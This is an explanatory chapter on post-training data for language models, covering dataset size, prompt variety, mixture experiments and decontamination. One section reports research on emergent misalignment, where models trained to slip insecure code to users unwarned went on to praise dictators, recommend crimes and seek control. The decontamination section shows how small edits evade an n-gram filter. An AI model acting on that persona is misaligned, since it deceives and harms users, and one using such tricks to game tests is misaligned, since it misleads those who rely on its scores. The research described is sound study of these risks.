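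Even a small dataset can take a lot of work to produce. Muennighoff and colleagues obtained answers to all 59,029 questions before choosing a thousand, and Ye and colleagues ran several strong models on the harder part of a huge collection. Their methods reduce the computing needed to train the final model, but much of the work moves to selecting the examples.

The model trained on the thousand examples also fell short of the best results at the time. A DeepSeek model of the same size, trained by SFT on about 800,000 examples, scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. Its training answers came from a different teacher, so the number of examples may not account for the whole difference. Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether a thousand examples could match that score.

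### What keeps improving with more data

The best evidence for large sets comes from Guha and colleagues, who ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build reasoning data. Most used 31,600 examples and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Results improved as the set grew from 316 examples to 31,600, and on many tests they were still improving at about a million. The table combines three sets of their results, in percent:

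| Test | Before training | 100,000 examples | 1.2 million examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 36.2 | 43.7 | 64.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.0 | 54.3 | 69.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.0 | 41.0 | 53.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 53.0 | 86.8 | 93.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 24.6 | 51.0 | 53.7 |
| MATH500 | 70.8 | 89.0 | 90.0 |

The MATH500 score rose only one point over the last 1.1 million examples, partly because the model had few problems left to solve. Over the same examples, the programming score rose about 21 points, which was most of its total improvement. Long reasoning helps little when a model does not know the relevant facts. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of specialist knowledge, the score fell from 12.7% before training to 10.2% after all 1.2 million examples.

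Large datasets need selection too. The researchers filtered three million questions to get 850,000 mathematics examples, which cover about 53,000 questions. Choosing questions that a model rated difficult, or that drew long answers, worked better than choosing at random.

Filtering the answers, however, brought no clear benefit. In one experiment, Guha and colleagues generated 63,200 answers and cut them to 31,600 by various methods. For mathematics, no method did better than random selection. Better answers helped a great deal in LIMA and LIMO, but the answers here all came from one strong teacher, DeepSeek R1, and probably varied much less in quality than forum posts or solutions by many different people and models.

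Several answers to the same question can be nearly as useful as new questions. In sets of 31,600 science examples, one answer per question gave an average score of 35.0 and sixteen answers per question gave 36.2, a difference close to the measurement error. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) also treats adding questions and adding answers per question as separate ways to enlarge a set, and compares them using seven SFT sets of 36,000 to 2.2 million examples.

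For preference data, new prompts seem to matter more than extra pairs for existing prompts. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that DPO results improved with the number of different prompts, while new pairs for existing prompts brought no clear gain. A second pair may only repeat a contrast the model has already learned, whereas a second long solution to the same problem can show it another method.

The Olmo 3 results point in the same direction as OpenThoughts, although many things changed at once. Ettinger and colleagues later continued the RL of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, and released the better model as Olmo 3.1 Think. Here it is with the assistant of the same size from the previous generation:

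| Test | OLMo 2 Instruct | Olmo 3.1 Think |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 4.6 | 80.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 10.6 | 83.3 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 36.4 | 68.1 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 77.1 | 86.4 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 37.2 | 30.9 |

The newer model has a different base model and reasons at length before answering, so only part of the change comes from more post-training data. Still, the largest gains were in skills that a program can check, and recall of facts got worse.

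The amount of data needed depends on the skill. One or two thousand good examples can be enough for a consistent style and ordinary helpfulness, and LIMA learned to hold a conversation from 30 more. Performance on easier mathematics levels off somewhere before 100,000 examples. Performance on contest mathematics and programming was still improving at a million, at least in a small model.

### When more preference training makes a model worse

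A larger preference set can give worse results than a smaller one. UltraMix, for example, produced better models than the larger Tülu 3 preference data. Djuhera and colleagues tested UltraMix on six further models that had been through SFT on different data, so its advantage does not depend on one starting point. But UltraMix also has better pairs, so the result does not show that a larger number is harmful in itself. In the *Tulu 3* experiments with different numbers of prompts, using more prompts gave better results.

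Training for too many steps is a separate risk. DPO can keep widening the gap between two answers after the model has learned the intended difference, as in Geng and colleagues' experiment with headings, and RL can train the model to exploit a weak grader more and more. The training score would improve steadily in both cases, so a developer would need separate tests to know when to stop.

### A small set inside a very large one

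Most developers add small collections to a large mixture instead of training on them alone. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* measures the effect of adding NADA, a collection in Arabic and English about Islamic ethics, theology and law. Seven experts spent about a year writing and reviewing it. They compared answers from three models and kept a prompt only if at least one answer was unacceptable, so nearly every example addresses a fault they had seen.

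NADA has 2,782 demonstrations for 2,546 different prompts, and 5,386 preference pairs for 2,243 prompts. The researchers trained three versions of a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model: one on an existing data mixture, one on that mixture plus the new demonstrations, and one on the mixture plus both the demonstrations and the preference pairs. The new demonstrations made up less than 0.1% of the SFT examples, and the new pairs made up about 3% of the preference data.

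Three senior experts then compared the models' answers to 150 new prompts without knowing which model wrote which. The table gives shares of all their judgments:

| Comparison | First model better | Second model better | Tie | Both failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No addition vs. new demonstrations | 14.4% | 51.3% | 19.8% | 14.4% |
| No addition vs. both additions | 12.7% | 45.8% | 22.8% | 18.8% |
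| New demonstrations vs. both additions | 20.9% | 28.0% | 36.4% | 14.7% |

The demonstrations had a clear effect despite being a tiny share of the mixture, probably because the rest had few similar questions to counteract them. However, the model trained with the new demonstrations won 80.0% of the judgments on one expert's prompts but only 33.3% on another's, and the second result could have been chance.

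Its answers were also more than twice as long, averaging 340 words compared with 152, and longer answers were more likely to win. The experts' guidelines called for context and an account of scholarly disagreements, so the experts partly wanted longer answers. The evaluation cannot separate a preference for this content from a general preference for long answers. All three judges favoured the new model overall, but they often disagreed about individual prompts. Their agreement score was 0.14, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They had also helped create the guidelines, so they were judging how well the model followed their own approach.

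General abilities hardly changed. On MMLU, the model scored 56.3 without the additions and 56.0 with the new demonstrations. On a test of Islamic knowledge, it scored 74.2 and 74.0, respectively. The demonstrations changed how the model answered questions about Islam but did not add to its knowledge, much as the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis would predict.

The new preference pairs added little. The model with both the new demonstrations and the new pairs beat the one with only the new demonstrations slightly more often than it lost, but the difference was not statistically significant. Two of the experts also marked a number of the first model's answers as failures on prompts that the model without the pairs had mostly handled adequately.

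## Spreading and mixing the prompts

A thousand prompts can cover hundreds of kinds of request or only one. Developers therefore have to decide how varied their prompts should be and what share should come from each source.

### What can vary and how to measure it

Prompts can differ in at least seven ways, shown here with invented examples:

| Property | One prompt | A prompt that differs mainly in this property |
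|---|---|---|
| Task | Summarize this article about bees. | Translate this article about bees. |
| Topic | Summarize this article about bees. | Summarize this article about income tax. |
| Difficulty | What is 12 × 9? | What is the last digit of 12 to the power of 99? |
| Length | Can my landlord raise the rent? | The same question with a ten-page lease pasted in |
| Language | What time is it in Tokyo? | Wie spät ist es in Tokio? |
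| Turns | Write a toast for my sister. | The same request, followed by two rounds of changes |
| Constraints | Write a poem about rain. | Write a poem about rain in four lines without the word "wet". |

A dataset that covers varied topics can still be uniform in other ways. The Tülu 3 demonstrations range from mathematics to safety, but Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues found in *Fixing It in Post* (2025) that 95% have only one turn and 95% are in English.

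The simplest way to measure variety is to count the examples in each category. Djuhera and colleagues used a Llama model to sort every example into one of 12 task categories. Such counts are easy to read, but they don't show variety within a category. For example, a set of arithmetic problems and a set of calculus problems would both count as mathematics.

InsTag, a method from 2023, uses finer labels. ChatGPT writes free-form tags for each prompt, and software merges tags that mean the same thing. A request to repair a sorting function might get the tags "Python", "debugging" and "sorting". The number of different tags in a dataset indicates its variety, and the average number of tags per prompt indicates how complex the prompts are.

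Another approach needs no labels. An embedding model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that prompts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two embeddings *a* and *b* is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated:

$$\text{sim}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Embeddings can catch paraphrases that a comparison of wording misses, such as the two requests for a poem about the sea that passed the *Self-Instruct* filter. A developer can average the distances between prompts to measure how varied a set is, or reject any prompt too close to one already chosen. The average can be misleading, because a set with five hundred copies each of two unrelated prompts has a large average distance but contains only two distinct requests.

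The Vendi score deals with this by estimating how many distinct prompts a set effectively contains. For *n* prompts, it starts from a table *K* of all their pairwise similarities, divides the table by *n* and computes the eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_n, which add up to 1. When a set consists of groups of identical prompts, and the groups are unrelated to each other, each nonzero eigenvalue is simply one group's share of the set. The score is:

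$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

Take three prompts, of which the first two are identical and the third is unrelated:

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues of *K*/3 are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the zero adds nothing to the sum. The sum is 0.637, so the score is exp(0.637), or 1.89. It is slightly below 2 because the two different requests are not equally common.

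| Set of prompts | Eigenvalues | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| Three unrelated | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 3 |
| Two with a similarity of 0.5, one unrelated | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 2.75 |
| Two identical, one unrelated | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 1.89 |
| Three identical, one unrelated | 3/4, 1/4, 0, 0 | 1.75 |
| Three identical | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |

Adding a third copy of the same prompt lowers the score from 1.89 to 1.75, although the set has grown. A collection of unrelated nonsense would also score well, so a high score does not mean that the prompts are useful. The score also depends on the embedding, which may capture topic well but difficulty badly. Developers can learn which kinds of variety help only by running training experiments.

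### Experiments that hold the size fixed

Larger datasets are often more varied too, so a fair test of variety has to keep the number of examples the same. The most recent such test, *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026), used sets of 500 to 16,000 mathematics problems from one collection. A Qwen3 model wrote 128 answers to each problem in the smallest set and four to each in the largest, so every set began with about 64,000 answers. The researchers then removed the wrong answers and trained four models on these sets. The number of different problems made little difference to the models' scores on five mathematics tests.

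Yu and colleagues think the models mainly learn how to organise a long solution, and that they can learn this from a few problems. In support, they trained one model on 444 problems and another on 643, using only problems that each model could already solve at least seven times out of eight. Both still improved on other problems. But these experiments used only mathematics problems, so they provide little evidence about how many kinds of task a dataset needs.

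In *A helps B while B hurts A*, Siboni and Rostami (2026) varied the kinds of task instead. They had GPT-5-mini turn research papers on motor control into eight types of exercise, including definitions, multiple-choice questions, critiques of a study's methods, and multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts. Each training set had 6,000 examples split equally among one to six types, and they tested the model on types it had not been trained on. For Qwen3-32B, the choice of types explained 77% of the variation in accuracy on new mixtures, while the number of types explained 11%.

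Training on some types made the model worse at others. Replacing an average type with critiques lowered accuracy on multi-hop questions by 9 to 12 percentage points in every Qwen3 model tested. Training on definitions helped with multi-hop questions, but training on multi-hop questions made the model worse at definitions. Training Qwen3-32B on all seven other types raised its multi-hop accuracy only from 20% to 22%, while leaving out critiques and two other types raised it to 34%.

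Siboni and Rostami prove that, in experiments of this kind, "more tasks help" means only that the average added task helps. Take an invented model that starts at 20% accuracy. Training on type A adds 6 points, B adds 3 and C subtracts 3, and the effects simply add up:

| Types in the training set | Accuracy | Average |
|---|---|---|
| One | A 26%, B 23%, C 17% | 22% |
| Two | A and B 29%, A and C 23%, B and C 20% | 24% |
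| Three | A, B and C 26% | 26% |

On average, each extra type adds 2 points, but the best training set leaves out type C. So although earlier work on FLAN and *Super-NaturalInstructions* found that models improved with more tasks, some of those tasks may have done harm.

The scores measure how closely an answer resembles one by GPT-5-mini, and no person judged the answers. When the total number of examples is fixed, a set with fewer types has more examples of each, which may account for part of the gain. Choosing types for one target lowered accuracy on the other tasks by 2.4 points on average. That drop matters more to the developer of a general assistant, who has no single target.

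The best number of tasks may also depend on the amount of data. Jung and Jung (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Task Mixture Effects in Small-scale Instruction Tuning*, tested 51 mixtures of programming, mathematics, history questions, grammar correction and creative writing. One or two tasks worked best for small datasets and three for larger ones. Programming and mathematics worked well together, while programming and creative writing interfered with each other.

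*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) provides evidence that varied selections train better models. Its method chooses examples that help a model when included in its prompt, and keeps the selection varied by grouping similar examples and limiting the cosine similarity between chosen ones. Removing either of these two steps made the trained models worse, although they still did better than models trained on the full dataset.

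### Why a few good sources can beat many

The OpenThoughts experiments seem to count against variety. Guha and colleagues first compared 27 sources of programming questions by training a model on 31,600 examples from each, with all the answers written by DeepSeek R1. The best source led to an average score 17.2 points higher than the worst. They then combined the top-ranked sources in equal parts, keeping the total at 31,600:

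| Sources of programming questions | Average of all tests | Programming tests |
|---|---|---|
| Best 1 | 39.9 | 23.1 |
| Best 2 | 41.3 | 27.3 |
| Best 4 | 38.6 | 24.2 |
| Best 8 | 37.0 | 21.8 |
| Best 16 | 36.4 | 20.8 |

Mathematics and science gave similar results, and no subject benefited from more than two sources. The final dataset uses two sources each for programming and science and one for mathematics.

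Two sources did better than one, even though each added source ranked below the ones already in the mixture. Average quality fell as sources were added, so the experiment cannot show whether sixteen equally good sources would beat two. The number of sources is also a poor measure of variety, because one large collection may contain more kinds of question than several small ones.

The choice of tests also affects the results. Guha and colleagues tested only mathematics, programming and science, where a similar approach suits many problems. The results showing a benefit from variety, such as those for LIMA and InstructGPT, come from tests with a broader range of requests. A few good sources may be enough for a narrow skill, but a general assistant needs good examples of each main kind of request. Extra sources are worth adding if they cover something new and are nearly as good as the rest.

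### How narrow training can change unrelated behaviour

Training on one narrow task can also make a model behave badly on subjects the dataset never mentions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that a model trained on 6,000 such examples starts to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about things unrelated to code.

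The users in the training examples did not ask for insecure code, and the assistant did not warn them about it. Betley and colleagues compared this training set with two controls, which *Follow the Gradient* (2026) also describes:

| Training set | What the user wants | What the assistant writes | Bad behaviour on unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Ordinary code | Code with security flaws | Yes |
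| Secure code | Ordinary code | Safe code | No |
| Educational | Flawed code for a security course | Code with security flaws | Largely absent |

The secure code was as narrow as the insecure code, so narrowness alone does not cause the problem. The flawed code alone does not cause it either, because the educational examples contain nearly the same text. The assistant's apparent intent seems to matter. In the insecure set, the assistant gives users something harmful without telling them, while in the educational set it does what they asked.

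How often this happens depends on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the original rate of about 20% came from eight questions that were chosen afterwards because their answers were interesting. The rate was 6% on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A DeepSeek model trained on secure code continued with "end the friendship", while the same model trained on insecure code described tracking the person down with a gun. They confirmed the effect in GPT-4o. Of 12 open models, each trained twice, only two showed it both times, and these had more than 200 billion parameters each. Three others showed it once.

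The misalignment usually appeared after the models had learned most of the task. In five of the seven affected runs, the researchers could have stopped training before any significant misalignment and still had a model with at least 90% of its final skill at writing insecure code. A developer who wants to stop in time has to test the model on unrelated questions during training, because misalignment can't be predicted from its progress on the task.

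*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect even more fragile. A few good examples seemed to fix a misaligned model almost at once, mostly because the answers in the good and bad examples differed in length. When the researchers made the lengths similar, they could move the models back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

One explanation is that the model learns to play a type of character. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examined features, which are recurring patterns in a model's internal activity. The feature that pushed GPT-4o most strongly towards misalignment, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters in the pretraining text. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the origins of such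 features in four open models and found many stories about villains and domination. Strengthening a single feature made well-behaved models misaligned in up to 62% of cases.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested whether such a persona is necessary. It identified a small set of directions in a model's internal activity before any training on bad data. Blocking these directions during training reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model, without any training, raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%. Both results support the idea that the bad examples bring out a persona the model already had.

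A second explanation is that general misbehaviour is easier to learn than misbehaviour restricted to code. According to *Follow the Gradient*, some researchers argue that it is a more stable solution with a lower loss. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) lists a third explanation, that models store many features in overlapping form, so strengthening one also strengthens its neighbours. These explanations can all be partly true. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before the narrow training to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards, which suggests that much depends on what the model already contains.

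The cause was still unsettled in November 2026. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the explanations rest on different data, models and training methods, so nobody can compare them directly. The kind of misbehaviour also varies with the data. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice give directly harmful recommendations.

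*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* also discusses the objection that these experiments, which train on narrow data alone, are a poor stand-in for the full training of an assistant. The critics recommend mixing in harmless data. In a broad mixture, most examples would contradict the idea that the assistant is malicious.

### How the Olmo 3 researchers chose their mixture

*Fixing It in Post* complains that even open projects often leave out the experiments behind their mixing proportions. Ettinger and colleagues published some of theirs for Olmo 3 Think. They began with a base of 100,000 reasoning examples from OpenThoughts3 and trained a separate model on the base plus up to 100,000 examples from each other category. In two further runs, they replaced the programming examples in the base. This took much less computing than repeated training on the full mixture of more than two million.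 The table gives the average of nine tests and three of the individual scores:

| Training set | Average | HumanEval (programming) | AlpacaEval (chat) | IFEval (precise instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.2 | 35.4 | 19.0 | 35.7 |
| Base + safety | 40.9 | 31.7 | 33.0 | 40.9 |
| Base + Aya (many languages) | 41.9 | 30.5 | 30.2 | 39.6 |
| Base + WildChat and OpenAssistant | 44.2 | 28.7 | 38.5 | 48.8 |
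| Base + persona-based instructions | 45.9 | 25.0 | 34.2 | 70.4 |
| Base + SYNTHETIC-2 (mostly mathematics) | 47.3 | 39.6 | 26.9 | 53.4 |
| Base with Nvidia's Nemotron code | 34.5 | 22.6 | 16.6 | 26.6 |
| Base with Python algorithms | 36.9 | 30.5 | 18.1 | 29.4 |

Adding real users' chats doubled the chat score. Adding persona-based instructions, which set precise conditions, nearly doubled the score on a test of following such conditions, and that test accounts for more than half of the persona data's gain in the average score. Four of the five additions lowered the model's HumanEval score.

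Both replacements for the programming examples lowered the average score, but Ettinger and colleagues used both in the final mixture because their rule was to include at least part of any dataset that raised the score on at least one test. The Python data raised the score on a second programming test from 34.7 to 37.8, and it makes up a fifth of the final examples. The case for the Nemotron code is weaker because it raised only one score, by 2 points on a test of graduate-level science.

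Each addition in these experiments also made the training set larger, so part of the gain may come from having more data of any kind. The researchers also ran the experiments on an OLMo 2 model. Olmo 3 had been trained on far more instructions and reasoning before post-training, so it may have needed a different balance.

In a similar set of experiments for Olmo 3 Instruct, adding safety data lowered the average score from 29.0 to 27.0, but none of the eight tests measured safety. A developer who chose only by the average would have left the safety data out. For the preference data of Olmo 3 Think, such experiments took a lot of compute because the reasoning traces were long, so Ettinger and colleagues compared prompt mixtures using answers without traces and repeated only the best three with reasoning.

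Software can also adjust the proportions during training. *DynamixSFT* estimates how much a training step on each dataset would improve the model at that point, then samples more often from the most useful datasets. It keeps the proportions close to the original so that no dataset disappears. On an older Tülu collection of 16 datasets, this improved results by up to 2.2%.

The proportions do not always matter much. *A Unified Moral-Value Dataset for Instruction Tuning* (2026) mixed a dataset about moral values with the Tülu 3 demonstrations in several ratios, and the average scores stayed between 70.8 and 71.2. Even training on the moral-value data alone gave similar gains. The model had only 1.7 billion parameters, though, and the tests measured general abilities that it had probably learned mostly in pretraining. An average can also stay the same while some skills improve and others decline,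 as the Olmo 3 results show.

### Tülu 3 and SmolTalk compared

Most published mixtures come with their own models and training settings, so their results are hard to compare. Djuhera and colleagues trained the same models with the same settings on two large open mixtures: the Tülu 3 demonstrations and SmolTalk, which Hugging Face built for small conversational models.

| | Tülu 3 | SmolTalk |
|---|---|---|
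| Examples | 940,000 | 1,040,000 |
| Mathematics | 36% | 23% |
| Information seeking | 25% | 20% |
| Programming | 15% | 13% |
| Editing, creative writing, brainstorming and advice | About 10% | About 30% |
| Conversations with several turns | 5% | 70% |

Despite these differences, Llama 3.1 8B scored similarly after training on either dataset, averaging 50.3 on 14 tests with Tülu 3 and 51.4 with SmolTalk. Tülu 3 was better for programming, scoring 58.5 on HumanEval compared with 54.5 for SmolTalk. None of the 14 tests measured long conversations, where SmolTalk's many turns should help most.

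The researchers then tried to combine the best of both mixtures. The model that sorted the examples had also rated every prompt and answer for quality. They took a tenth of each mixture and kept only examples with excellent prompts and highly rated answers, about 80,000 in all. A model trained on these examples did slightly worse overall than one trained on 100,000 examples from SmolTalk, and it was worse at programming than models trained on either mixture. Strict filtering had changed the mix of tasks, for instance reducing information seeking to 12%.

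Adding back about 3,000 examples of slightly lower quality from the categories that had shrunk raised the HumanEval score from 48.8 to 51.2 and the school mathematics score from 66.6 to 69.5. The change was also partly meant to help models follow precise instructions, but the Llama model got slightly worse at this while a smaller model got better. UltraMix needed a similar fix.

Applying the method to the full mixtures produced TuluTalk, which has 808,000 examples. All five models tested had their highest average score when trained on TuluTalk, but the margins were small. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 51.6, only 0.2 points higher than with SmolTalk. TuluTalk's smaller size is a clearer advantage, with 14% fewer examples than Tülu 3 and 23% fewer than SmolTalk.

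### Removing test questions from the mixture

All these comparisons depend on tests that the models were not trained on. Questions from public tests can enter a training set through forums, chat logs or other datasets, and a model trained on them may score well because it has memorized the answers. Developers therefore remove training examples that overlap with the tests, a step called decontamination.

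Ettinger and colleagues did this for the demonstrations, preference data and RL prompts of Olmo 3. Their software, from the Tülu 3 project, splits each test question into all its sequences of eight consecutive tokens. It removes a training example that contains at least half of them. A question of *L* tokens has *L* − 7 such sequences, so a question of 27 tokens has 20, and a training example that shares 10 or more has to go:

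| Training example | Shared sequences | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the question | 20 | Removed |
| Copy with the 14th token changed | 12 | Removed |
| Only the first 17 tokens | 10 | Removed |
| Only the first 16 tokens | 9 | Kept |
| Copy with the 9th and 18th tokens changed | 4 | Kept |
| Translation into another language | 0 | Kept |

Each token in the middle of the question belongs to eight sequences, so changing one token can break up to eight of them. Two well-spaced changes are therefore enough to hide a near-copy of a short question. Changing two names in a mathematics problem leaves the problem and its answer the same, although changing two numbers may create a new problem.

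The rule can also remove harmless examples. Many test questions share stock phrases, such as an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer on its own line. A short question may consist largely of such a phrase. Ettinger and colleagues inspected the matches for each test and set the software to ignore generic wording. In mathematics they also ignored sequences of mostly single-character tokens, since unrelated problems can contain the same string of digits and symbols.

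For the experiments that start RL directly from the base model, they also removed overlaps between the RL prompts and the pretraining and midtraining data. Otherwise, the model might already have been trained on the problems it was supposed to learn to solve.
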